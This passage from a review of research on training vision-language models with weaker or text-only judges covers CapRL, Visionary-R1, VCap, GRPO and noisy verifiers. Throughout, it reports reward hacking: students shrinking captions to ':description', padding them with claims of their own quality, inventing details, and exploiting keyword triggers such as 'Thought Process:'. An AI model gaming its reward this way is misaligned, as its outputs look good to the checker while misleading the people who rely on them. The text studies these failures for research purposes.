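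The same model was also the student. Training it on pairs chosen with the checklists raised its average on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 82.7 percent, while training it on pairs chosen only by outcome lowered the average to 75.8 percent. Correct answers evidently don't guarantee useful preferences. This matters for Mim and colleagues' method, which uses the true label to decide which description is better.

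Finetuning on a capable judge's preferences doesn't always reduce hallucination either. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) compared labels from different sources on the same candidate outputs. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 52.7 to 43.7 percent with GPT-4V's ratings and to 42.3 percent with CLIP similarity. For InternVL3, a newer model, the share rose from 27.0 to 30.3 percent with GPT-4V's ratings.

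Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues' own method did much better on this measure, with 18.7 percent for LLaVA-1.5 and 21.0 for InternVL3. The method breaks the student's internal activity into features and calculates what share of the features active in the output are also active for the image. The tuned LLaVA-1.5 mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the pictures, though. The researchers attribute part of GPT-4V's weakness as a judge to its preference for cautious phrases such as "appears to be", which the student then learns.

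None of these studies trains the same student twice, once on a judge's preferences with the image and once on the same judge's preferences without it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, come closest, but they tested the judges themselves, which were scoring models trained on existing preference pairs with or without the images. On new pairs from one of the training datasets, the model with images picked the preferred output 87.1 percent of the time and the text-only model 85.4 percent.

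This result is weaker evidence for text-only judges than it looks, because the text-only models had learned habits of wording peculiar to each dataset. In one dataset, the rejected outputs were correct answers with errors added, and the additions tended to bring in irrelevant details that a model could spot without knowing what was in the picture. When Li and colleagues tested the text-only models on other datasets, these shortcuts stopped working. The models trained with images had picked up many of the same shortcuts, and their average accuracy fell from 91.4 to 68.1 percent.

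Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, try to remove such clues from the pairs. A language model inserts a specific error into a good answer while keeping the style and length the same, so the correct label is known without a judge. Finetuning on 30,000 of these pairs improved LLaVA models by an average of 6.5 percent across ten benchmarks, but Qwen2.5-VL by only 1.5 percent.

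## Using a weaker model's score as a reinforcement-learning reward

Preference training usually uses pairs of outputs that researchers assemble before training, whereas in reinforcement learning the judge scores new outputs throughout training. This favours a small judge that takes little compute to run, because it must produce a very large number of scores. It also makes the judge's errors matter more, because the student learns to produce whatever scores highly, including outputs that the judge overrates.

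### How group relative policy optimization works

The main systems in this line of research use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek developed for mathematical problems in text. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward and reinforce outputs that beat the prediction. GRPO drops that network. The student writes several outputs for the same input, and the group's average reward takes the place of the prediction. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, give the formula for the advantage of output *i* in a group with rewards R₁ to R_n:

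A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) ÷ std(R)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of outputs with a negative advantage.

Suppose a student writes four captions for a photograph, and each caption's reward is the share of four questions that it helps to answer. If the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the mean is 0.625, the standard deviation is about 0.28, and the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the rewards are instead 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75, the first caption is still ahead by only one question, but its advantage rises to 1.73 because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies small gaps. Training reinforces that caption even if the extra correct answer was a lucky guess. If all four captions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and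 the student learns nothing from the scores for this photograph.

The student's parameters then change so as to raise

J = average over i of min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

where ρ_i is the output's current probability divided by its probability when the student wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, for example, the student gains nothing from making a good output more than 20 percent more probable in one round of updates. D measures how far the student has drifted from a frozen copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting, much as it does in direct preference optimization.

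### CapRL: rewarding captions that help a text-only model

A good caption should let someone who can't see the picture answer questions about it. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, turned this idea into a reward:

1. The student, Qwen2.5-VL with three billion parameters, receives an image and an instruction to describe it, and writes a group of captions. It does not receive the questions.
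2. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, receives one of the captions and a multiple-choice question about the image, and picks an option.
3. A program compares the choice with an answer key and records 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.
4. The caption's reward is the average over N such attempts.

In symbols, with M as the text-only model, *c* as the caption, and q_k and a_k as the question and the correct answer in attempt *k*:

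R(c) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[ M(c, shuffle(q_k)) = a_k ]

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. N can exceed the number of questions about an image because the procedure draws questions at random and may repeat them.

Unlike Adhikari and Lapata's judge, this text-only model does not judge whether statements about the image are true. It answers questions as if the caption were accurate, and its answers are checked against an answer key. Xing and colleagues give the example "What color is the frisbee?" If the caption mentions a red frisbee, the model answers "red". If the caption wrongly described the frisbee as green, the model would presumably answer "green" and the caption would receive no reward. The reward can therefore penalise a false visual detail that a text-only judge could not detect, but only if one of the questions asks about it.

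Language models tend to favour certain option positions whatever the question. Shuffling the options for each attempt keeps a caption from scoring higher just because the right answer was in a favoured position. Xing and colleagues trained with different numbers of attempts per caption (N) and tested the resulting captions on five benchmarks. The average score was 40.6 percent without training, 47.3 with one attempt, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight. Even one attempt, which gives the noisiest reward, produced most of the gain.

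The method also needs questions that depend on the image. If the text-only model can answer from general knowledge, a useless caption gets the same reward as a good one. Xing and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model answer every candidate question four times with the image and four times without it. They kept the questions it usually got right with the image and wrong without it, which left questions on about 75,000 images. Training on 20,000 examples that had failed the filter gave results 1.1 percent worse on average than training on 20,000 that had passed. The difference was small partly because the filter is strict and also removes questions whose wording gives only slight clues to the answer.

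Rewarding a caption by its usefulness predates CapRL. *CapWAP* (2020) trained a captioning model on question–answer pairs, but first had to train it on ordinary caption data because its early captions so rarely led to a correct answer. In *Zero-shot Visual Question Answering with Language Model Feedback* (2023), the reward came from the probability that a text-only language model, FLAN-T5-XXL, assigned to the correct answer given the caption.

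### Where CapRL's correct answers come from

Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, a model 24 times the size of the student, wrote CapRL's answer key without human authors, generating five questions with answers from each image. Although the text-only model is weak, the information about what is in the image comes from a strong model that received the image. In this respect, CapRL's answer key resembles the checklists that Yu and colleagues gave their mid-sized judge.

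Qwen2.5-VL-3B filtered the questions, and Xing and colleagues then trained the same model. The surviving questions are therefore mostly ones the model could already answer when asked directly. Training on them plausibly teaches it to write down details it had been leaving out, but is unlikely to teach it to recognise things it couldn't recognise before. Xing and colleagues themselves describe the training as unlocking abilities the model already had.

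The filter should also remove some of the larger model's mistakes, since both models have to agree on an answer. But the models belong to the same family and may misread a chart in the same way. *LineupRL* (2026) tested the CapRL recipe as a baseline on time-series charts, where a program can check answers against the underlying numbers. A vision-language model wrote 95,329 questions about 9,985 charts. Of these questions, 50.6 percent were ambiguous, wrong or impossible to compute from the data, and another 21.5 percent had the wrong answer marked as correct, so only about 28 percent passed. The share of bad questions is probably lower for ordinary photographs, because exact values are hard to read off a chart, but CapRL reports its largest gains on charts and documents.

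### Better captions, and judges that the student learned to exploit

Xing and colleagues tested the captions with a procedure called Prism, in which a fixed text-only model answers benchmark questions using only the caption. They also trained two more students on direct scores. For one, the judge was UnifiedReward, a three-billion-parameter model built to rate outputs. For the other, it was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself. Both judges received the image. These are the accuracies in percent:

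| Who wrote the captions | InfoVQA | ChartQA | MMStar | MMMU | MathVision | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, before training | 40.2 | 65.6 | 46.4 | 35.1 | 22.6 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, without this training | 60.8 | 80.2 | 55.0 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 48.3 |
| 3B, trained with CapRL | 64.8 | 80.5 | 55.0 | 38.1 | 23.4 | 48.3 |
| 3B, trained on UnifiedReward's scores | 33.6 | 54.9 | 45.4 | 36.3 | 24.5 | 38.4 |
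| 3B, trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B's scores | 49.3 | 71.4 | 47.7 | 36.4 | 24.1 | 42.5 |

The CapRL student matched a model 24 times its size. About two-thirds of its total gain came from four benchmarks of charts and infographics, where a more complete caption contains more of the printed numbers. On MathVision, a set of math problems, it gained less than a point. CapRL evidently improves the student's descriptions, but this test can't show whether it improves the student's reasoning, because the text-only model answers the questions. That model is also a finetuned version of the one that supplied the reward, so some of the gain may come from a caption style that suits it.

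The students trained on direct scores learned to exploit their judges' biases. UnifiedReward had been trained on short captions like those used with image generators, and it gave shorter captions higher scores. Its student wrote shorter and shorter captions until they were only ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the opposite bias, so its student wrote long passages that had little to do with the image, including repeated claims that the caption was high quality.

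Xing and colleagues conclude that such judges are fundamentally unreliable, but the failures support only a narrower conclusion about these two judges, because the comparison changes two things at once. CapRL replaces a judge's opinion with a test, and it also supplies answers from a 72-billion-parameter model. Neither judge was given those answers. A judge with the same questions and answers in its prompt might have been harder to fool, and CapRL might have done worse with questions from a three-billion-parameter model.

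The ablations in the 2025 paper vary the questions, the images and the number of attempts, but not the size of the text-only model. Testing different sizes would be useful because the best one isn't obvious. A very weak model would fail on questions that the caption answers, while a very strong one might work out the answer from a poor caption and so reward it. The number of questions per image made little difference. With one question, the average on five benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 48.0 percent, and with two or three it reached 48.5 percent.

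Good captions can also become training data for other models. Xing and colleagues had the CapRL student describe five million images, then used the captions in an intermediate stage of training new vision-language models. The models answered the benchmark questions themselves this time. In one set-up, the added stage raised their average over 12 benchmarks from 55.5 to 62.0 percent and their MathVista score from 41.6 to 48.1 percent. Much of the gain comes from the extra data. When they replaced only the captions in two existing datasets with the student's, the average rose by 2.0 points for one dataset and 2.8 for the other.

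### CapRL++: videos, length limits and a loss of precision

Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CapRL++*, extended the method to video. Their reward adds two terms to the accuracy of the text-only model:

R = R_accuracy + α R_format + β R_length

The format term applies to videos and rewards valid timestamps in chronological order. The length term is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls steadily to 0 at 3,072. It counters the student's incentive to write more, since a longer caption is more likely to cover what the questions ask and so can raise the accuracy reward. Without this term, more than 30 percent of the captions grew so long during training that the system had to cut them off.

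The models that wrote the questions also changed, to Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and some of their questions were about when an event happens. The student for video, Qwen3-VL-4B, trained first on images and then on about 20,000 sets of video questions. It averaged 26.1 percent on three video benchmarks, compared with 25.0 after training on videos alone and 20.7 before any of this training.

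In the Prism test for video, the student's average rose from 41.2 to 47.5 percent, slightly above the 46.9 of an untrained 32-billion-parameter model. Direct scores from an untrained Qwen3-VL-4B judge raised the same student to 44.7, more than half of that gain, compared with less than a third in the original CapRL experiment. The weaknesses of the earlier judges may therefore not be permanent.

More complete captions also contained more errors, or at least more claims that the reference captions didn't support. Recall is the share of the reference's details that appear in the caption, and precision is the share of the caption's claims that fit the reference. In percent:

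| Benchmark | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

Yang, Xing and colleagues attribute part of the drop in precision to correct details that the references leave out, and part to occasional hallucinations. The reward makes both likely, because an invented detail lowers it only by misleading the text-only model on one of the questions, while any additional true detail might raise it. A test on still images shows a milder version of the same pattern. Coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7 percent, while factuality rose only from 79.3 to 80.5. The gain in recall on Dream-1K may also somewhat overstate the improvement, because Gemini 3 Flash both rewrote the reference captions for that test and wrote some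 of the training questions.

Other researchers have noticed the problem. *CCCaption* (2026) lists wordy descriptions and severe hallucinations among the side effects of using reinforcement learning for captions. It rewards both completeness and correctness. Apple's *BalCapRL* rewards captions for being useful, covering the content of a reference caption, and being well written.

### The student as its own text-only judge

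CapRL trains a model to describe images. Xia and colleagues used a similar reward to make a question-answering model look at the image before answering. They had found that when GRPO rewarded only correct answers, their student learned a shortcut. On easy training questions, it wrote a line or two of empty "reasoning" and still answered correctly, so training reinforced the habit. On a harder question, such as how many p-values in a table were below 0.50, the student then reasoned incoherently and answered incorrectly.

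Visionary-R1 must therefore write a detailed description of the image, then its reasoning, then the answer. After that, the student's own language component receives the question and the description without the image and tries to answer. The total reward is

R = r_answer + r_format + 0.1 · r_description

where each term is 0 or 1, and the last is 1 if the language component gets the right answer from the description. The judge here is the student itself with less information, so no second model is necessary. The correct answers come from 11 existing datasets with about 273,000 questions.

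Even with a weight of 0.1, the description reward can strongly affect the advantages because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose all four outputs in a group have the right format and the right answer, and two of them also have a sufficient description. The rewards are 2.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 2.0, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The description reward alone therefore determines the advantages on easy questions, where the shortcut arises. If two of the four answers are wrong, and one correct output and one wrong output have sufficient descriptions, the advantages are 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09, which depend mostly on correctness.

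This version of the reward has two loopholes that CapRL closes. The student receives the question before it writes the description, so it can include the answer in the description ("four of the values are below 0.50"), and the language component only has to copy it. Xia and colleagues also used the 11 datasets without filtering them, so the language component can answer some questions from general knowledge, and a description can be rewarded even if it contributed nothing.

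Visionary-R1, which has three billion parameters, outperformed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best models of 2024, on several visual reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO on the same data improved the original model only slightly, and supervised finetuning on the bare answers made it worse on three of four benchmarks. But the comparison with ordinary GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the description reward, because Visionary-R1 also requires the student to write a description and reduces the penalty for drifting from the original model during training so that the student can write longer outputs.

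Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, use the same kind of self-judgment but object to adding the rewards together. A plain sum gives the same reward to an output with a correct answer and a useless description as to one with a wrong answer and a sufficient description, so the student can't learn which part to repeat. In the first of Vision-SR1's two passes, the model receives the image and writes a description, reasoning and an answer. In the second, it receives only the question and its own description and answers again. Each pass gets its own reward, advantage and drift penalty, and the two losses count equally.

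The paper is not entirely clear about what the second reward trains. It describes the reward as feedback on the description, but its formulas apply the second advantage to the tokens of the second pass, in which the student reasons from a description it has already written. Taken literally, the formulas train the student to reason well from a description and improve the description itself only indirectly.

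Li, Yu and colleagues trained models with three and seven billion parameters on about 47,000 questions from 24 datasets, and report better visual reasoning and fewer hallucinations. For a fair comparison, they retrained an earlier method, Vision-R1, on the same questions, rewarding only its answers. Any difference between the methods therefore can't be explained by the training data, but it could be explained by the separate description step. The second pass adds fairly little training time. For a seven-billion-parameter model, 20 training steps took about 13 hours instead of 10.5.

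Both methods aim to improve description and reasoning together. Their benchmark results measure the student's final answers with the image available, so they are better evidence about reasoning than CapRL's caption tests. The datasets supply the correct answers, so neither method relies on a weak model to determine them. The text-only pass just checks whether the description contained enough information to reach those answers.

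### Small judges that receive the image

A judge that sees the image could in principle work without an answer key, but the students that Xing and colleagues trained quickly exploited two such judges. Better training, which need not involve human labels, might make a small judge harder to exploit. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges*, a vision-language model writes pairs of answers in which one is better by construction, for instance because the model altered a detail in the other. The model then judges the pairs and trains on its explanations for the judgments it got right. *MR. Judge* uses a text-only model's explanations instead. Both methods make the model a better judge of answers, but whether a student then describes images or reasons better depends on a further round of training with the judge's scores.

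In *VCap*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a frozen vision-language model as the judge and give it the image, the student's caption and a reference caption by another model. The judge lists facts in the reference that the student's caption omits or contradicts, then checks each one against the image. An omission counts only if the image supports the missing fact, and the student loses nothing for contradicting the reference where the reference is wrong. The judge then scores the caption from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and quality of writing, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores.

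The paper calls this weak-to-strong generalization, but "weak" refers to the reference caption, not the judge. The judge has to decide which is right wherever the captions differ, and the argument does not require it to be weaker than the student.

The argument itself is a piece of probability theory. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference mentions *m* of them at random, and the student's caption contains *c* correct facts and *e* errors. The probability that the student's caption covers everything in the reference is

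P_complete = [c/N] × [(c − 1)/(N − 1)] × … × [(c − m + 1)/(N − m + 1)]

and the probability that no error concerns a fact in the reference, where the judge would notice it, is

P_correct = [(N − m)/N] × [(N − m − 1)/(N − 1)] × … with *e* factors in all.

If an image has 20 facts and the reference mentions three, a student that raises its number of correct facts from 10 to 15 raises P_complete from 0.11 to 0.40. With two errors, P_correct is 0.72, so most of the time the judge detects neither. A reference with six facts lowers P_correct to 0.48. A fuller reference makes the reward stricter, but the best possible caption still has all 20 facts and no errors. The student can therefore, in theory, surpass the captions that its judge uses.

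The proof assumes that the reference is a random sample, but real captions are not. Most captioning models mention a person in the foreground and leave out a socket on the wall, so a student gets little reward for details that references usually omit. The proof also assumes that the judge is right about every conflict, and the judge's scores from 0 to 10 only loosely follow these probabilities.

The results are still strong. The student, Qwen3-VL with eight billion parameters, rose from 77.9 to 81.5 percent on CapMAS, a test of image captions, and from 69.2 to 73.3 on another, DecapBench. Lu, Wang and colleagues then had the trained model write new references and used them to train a fresh copy of the original student, which scored 83.5 and 73.7, compared with GPT-5.4's 81.4 and 73.2. In a test on 500 images, human annotators confirmed about 4,100 omissions and 500 errors in the final model's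 captions, compared with about 8,000 and 1,000 in GPT-5.4's. The trained model's captions averaged about 1,500 words, four times as many as GPT-5.4's. Longer captions tend to omit less but leave more room for error, so the low number of errors is more impressive than the low number of omissions. The VCap reward and the annotators preferred the same caption in 61 percent of comparisons, a modest level of agreement, especially as ties counted in its favour.

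To find out what the judge needs, Lu, Wang and colleagues repeated the first round of training with one of its sources removed:

| What the judge receives besides the student's caption | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| (Student before training) | 77.9 | 69.2 |
| Image and reference caption | 81.5 | 73.3 |
| Reference caption only | 81.0 | 71.7 |
| Image only | 77.7 | 69.5 |

The studies of preference training lack this comparison of the judge's inputs. Without the image, the judge still produced 87 percent of the gain on CapMAS and 60 percent on DecapBench, but it produced almost none when it had the image and no reference. A judge can evidently produce most of the gain by comparing two texts, as long as one of them comes from an independent model that received the image. It also seems to make poor use of the image unless another caption gives it something specific to check.

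Another experiment compares reinforcement learning with supervised finetuning on the same judge's scores. The original student wrote eight captions per image, the judge picked the best one, and a copy of the student was finetuned on the chosen captions. Its CapMAS score fell slightly, from 77.9 to 77.7 percent, whereas reinforcement learning with the same reward raised the score to 81.5. Finetuning worked much better when the captions came from the final model, which had already been through reinforcement learning. A copy of the original student finetuned on that model's best captions scored 83.0.

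VCap trains the student only on description, but the student also became slightly better at answering questions directly from videos. Lu, Wang and colleagues report scores on four tests, and the average rose from 59.4 percent before training to 61.0 after it, a gain of 1.5 points before rounding. The paper states a gain of 2.8 points, which doesn't match its individual scores. The largest improvement was on VideoMMMU, from 57.0 to 60.4 percent, while the score on MLVU, a test with long videos, fell by 0.3 points.

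## How the judge's errors pass into the trained model

About four in ten of Adhikari and Lapata's debate traces support a wrong answer, yet finetuning on them raised 11 of 12 benchmark scores. The harm from wrong traces depends on how often the judge accepts wrong answers compared with right ones, and on whether its errors follow a pattern that the trained model can learn.

### The arithmetic of a fallible judge

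Suppose that a share *p* of the answers reaching the judge is right, and that the judge accepts right answers at a rate *t* and wrong ones at a rate *f*. Among the answers it accepts, the share that is right is

pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f)

If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, right answers earn *t* on average and wrong answers earn *f*. The average reward gap between them is therefore t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. With p = 0.5 and t = 0.7:

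| Wrong answers accepted (f) | Accepted answers that are right | Reward gap (t − f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 64% | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 54% | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 47% | −0.1 |

In the last row, the judge accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, so the accepted answers are less accurate than the original set, and training favors wrong answers. The middle column matters most for supervised finetuning, which imitates whatever the judge accepts, while the gap matters most for reinforcement learning, which compares rewards.

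For Adhikari and Lapata's judge in debates, *t* was about 0.70. The judge accepted at most 41 of the roughly 116 wrong answers in every 100 debates, so *f* was at most 0.35. Of the debaters' answers, 42 percent were right, compared with 59 percent of the answers the judge chose. Even the best debater had been right less than 59 percent of the time on its contested questions, so a debater that copied every verdict would have improved a little on them. This partly explains the students' improvement, but they also improved on benchmarks they had not trained on.

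### Errors that average out and errors that students learn

A judge might answer 100 yes/no questions about whether one umbrella is lower than another and get 60 right. If the 40 mistakes are random, nothing in the images predicts them, so a student that can already see the umbrellas does best by giving about 60 percent probability to the answer the image supports. It can then be right nearly every time, because it outputs the more probable answer. But if a judge with the same 60 percent accuracy errs on exactly the 40 images where one umbrella partly hides the other, the student can learn that pattern and will repeat the mistake on new images of this kind.

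*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and as systematic if the probability also depends on the question or on some property of the output, such as a keyword.

Random errors have some chance to average out in Adhikari and Lapata's data, because most MME questions come with three or four verdicts. If three verdicts were independent and each had a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority would be right 65 percent of the time. The real verdicts are not fully independent, because they come from one judge and the debates about a question share debaters.

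The wrong traces also contain reasoning for mistakes that vision-language models actually made, and such mistakes are probably harder to average out than random ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable reward signals, describes an experiment in which Zhu and Kang used a model's own errors as some or all of the "correct" answers for reinforcement learning. When these errors made up 10 percent of the labels, the student lost an average of 1.5 points across five mathematics benchmarks. When they made up all of the labels, it lost 9.8.

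### Weak-to-strong generalization

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI finetuned strong pretrained models on labels from weak ones and found that the strong models "consistently perform better than their weak supervisors". They introduced the term weak-to-strong generalization for this in 2023.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, which Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, use to test combinations of weak supervisors:

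performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same strong model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half the gap, a value of 0.5. The value is 0 when the student is no better than its supervisor, as one would expect if it had learned to reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and 1 when the wrong labels did not lower the student's accuracy.

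Nobody can calculate this number for Adhikari and Lapata's students, because the paper reports neither the judge's accuracy without the debaters nor the accuracy of a student trained on correct answers. The second omission is more serious, because without that student as a ceiling, we can't tell how much the wrong traces lowered accuracy.

The main risk is that the student learns the judge's mistakes, because a student with enough capacity can fit all of its labels, including the wrong ones. Adhikari and Lapata's small LoRA corrections may have limited this, but they protect less against a simple pattern of errors repeated across many examples.

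Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how far a student can get despite biased labels. In their simplified mathematical model, a concept is a direction in a space with very many dimensions, and the weak supervisor points in a slightly wrong direction. Let *d* be the distance between the student and the truth. If the student starts close enough to the truth, they prove that training pulls it closer with a strength of at least

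μd² − φd

where μ describes the shape of the loss and φ is an upper limit on the bias from the supervisor's labels. This expression is positive only while *d* is greater than φ/μ. A distant student therefore improves at first, but the guarantee runs out at a distance set by the supervisor's bias, and further training on the same labels does not change that limit.

Weak-to-strong generalization requires a pretrained student. In the same model, a student that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. Yao and colleagues then tested hundreds of intermediate checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Weak-to-strong generalization failed early in pretraining and appeared fairly abruptly later. The vision-language models in this research have all had extensive pretraining, so they plausibly meet this requirement, but Yao and colleagues'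 experiments used only text.

### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable verifier

In reinforcement learning, researchers often call the program or model that checks answers a verifier. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random verifier errors affect group relative policy optimization. If *w* is the probability that the student answers a question wrongly, their simplest formula is

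rate of change of w = −η × (t − f)/σ × w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except t − f is positive, apart from the minus sign, so the sign of the gap decides the direction of learning. Its size affects the speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that a gap of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. By the same rule, a gap of 0.1 would require about ten times as many.

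They tested this on about 10,000 Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, randomly flipping the verdicts of a good verifier. The model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems before training. These are the averages of five runs after 1,410 steps:

| Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Gap | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
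| 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

A gap of only −0.1 destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues note that failing models may write longer outputs, which the training software cuts off and scores as 0, so the true gap may have been lower.

In the two rows with a gap of 0.3, false positives did more damage than rejected right answers. Rad and colleagues connect this to their theory of late training, but that theory predicts the reverse, with faster progress when the verifier never rejects a right answer. The formula above explains the result better, because right answers were rare at the start. With w = 0.872, (t − f)/σ is about 1.6 for the strict verifier and 0.7 for the lenient one. The strict verifier gives a clearer signal because it rewards only right answers, even though it rejects most of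 them.

The title's claim of "rate, not fate", that noise delays learning without changing where it ends, is also less well supported than the effect of the sign. The noisy runs had not caught up when training stopped. Even in the theory, the claim does not hold when training includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, because the student then settles at a mixture of right and wrong answers that depends on the gap.

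In most other experiments with random errors, students also tolerated them, but the limit varied. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, after training with rewards flipped for 40 percent of the questions, compared with 75.9 percent after training with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent flipped, even though correct answers were still rewarded 70 percent of the time and wrong answers 30 percent, a gap of 0.4.

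Systematic errors can do far more harm at the same rate. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which a program can identify every verifier error. Both models started at about 20 percent and reached about 90 with a perfect verifier. The researchers then added specific flaws to it:

- When the verifier rejected right answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and reached a similar final accuracy, only later. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English merely delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.
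- When it accepted answers that were close to the correct number, false positives rose to nearly 100 percent of wrong answers by about step 50. Almost every output then earned the full reward, and accuracy stopped improving.
- When it accepted any output containing "Certainly", accuracy also stalled below its normal level.
- When it accepted any output containing "python", accuracy collapsed to nearly zero.

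The last two flaws differ only in the keyword. A model can write "Certainly" before correct working, but "python" led the models to write code and invent its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by conditional advantage, the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to outputs containing the trigger. A common trigger with a negative value leads to collapse, and one with a positive value usually leads to a plateau. A rare trigger with a negative value tends to disappear before it does harm.

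The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much its errors will harm the trained model. In another run, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models did worse, probably because the one-sided reward trained them to overestimate or underestimate.

Real judges have flaws similar to these artificial ones. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, single symbols or openings such as "Thought Process:" led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6 percent of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6 percent. When researchers trained a student against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs came to contain only "Thought Process:". In another comparison from the survey, training made the student worse when the judge was at most 81 percent accurate and better when the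 judge was at least 92 percent accurate. If the errors of an 81-percent judge were random and balanced, the gap would be about 0.6 and the student should have learned. Presumably the student could exploit the judge's errors, although the training set-up may also have contributed to the decline.

### Why a text-only judge invites invented detail

Adhikari and Lapata's judge rewards detail and consistency, and fluency probably influences its judgments too. All three often accompany a correct answer, but a student model can produce them without answering correctly.

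Suppose each visual detail adds 1 point to an output's score, and a detail that the judge recognises as invented costs *k* points instead. If the judge catches an invented detail with probability *c*, adding one changes the expected score by

(1 − c) − ck

This is positive whenever *c* is below 1 ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, inventing details raises the expected score if the judge catches fewer than half of them. With a penalty of 3 points, it does so only if the judge catches fewer than a quarter. The student can learn to avoid contradictions that would reveal an invention to a text-only judge, for example by repeating the invented object in its own description of the image. As it gets better at this, the chance of detection falls, while the student eventually runs out of true details to add.

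Adhikari and Lapata never trained the debaters to win, so their models had no opportunity to learn this. Mim and colleagues did train their model on a text-only judge's reaction, using sarcasm scores as the reward, and the model invented voiceovers.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for visual detail directly. The students, versions of Qwen3-VL with 2 to 32 billion parameters, received an image and a request and had to either answer or refuse. One reward depended only on the output's form and strongly favored refusals. Another added a comparison with keywords from a reference answer. A third also gave points for mentioning visual evidence, detected by keyword, and deducted points for hallucinations. A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how many outputs exploited the reward without doing the task.

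For the smallest student, that share was 42.6 percent with the first reward, 25.5 with the second and 27.7 with the third. On ambiguous requests, adding the evidence check raised it from 30.6 to 36.7 percent. A reward that contained more information about the image produced worse behaviour because the students had learned to pass the check by naming objects without basing their answers on them.

Larger students exploited the first reward less often (18.3 percent with 32 billion parameters), but more than half of the largest student's outputs were still worse than before reinforcement learning. In several settings, Yao and colleagues found that exploitation was more common among outputs that the reward rated above the untrained student's than among outputs overall. Training had therefore reinforced the bad outputs.

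### Reward models that ignore the image

Giving the judge the image does not remove the problem if the judge can score well from text alone. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li and colleagues trained reward models with images, then tested them without images. On familiar kinds of data, accuracy fell by only 2.8 points on average. For unfamiliar data, they used a text-only model to sort the test pairs into those it got right and those it got wrong. The models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the second group than on the first. They failed mostly on pairs with misleading wording, where a judge most needs the image.

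Li and colleagues also used reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from a vision-language model. On MM-Vet, a set of open questions about images, the model scored 43.4 without selection and 39.9 when one of the reward models picked the answers. That judge's picks were worse than an ordinary answer, as in the bottom row of the first table.

Their remedy puts the text-only model to use during training. Each training pair receives the weight

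text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + loss with the image)

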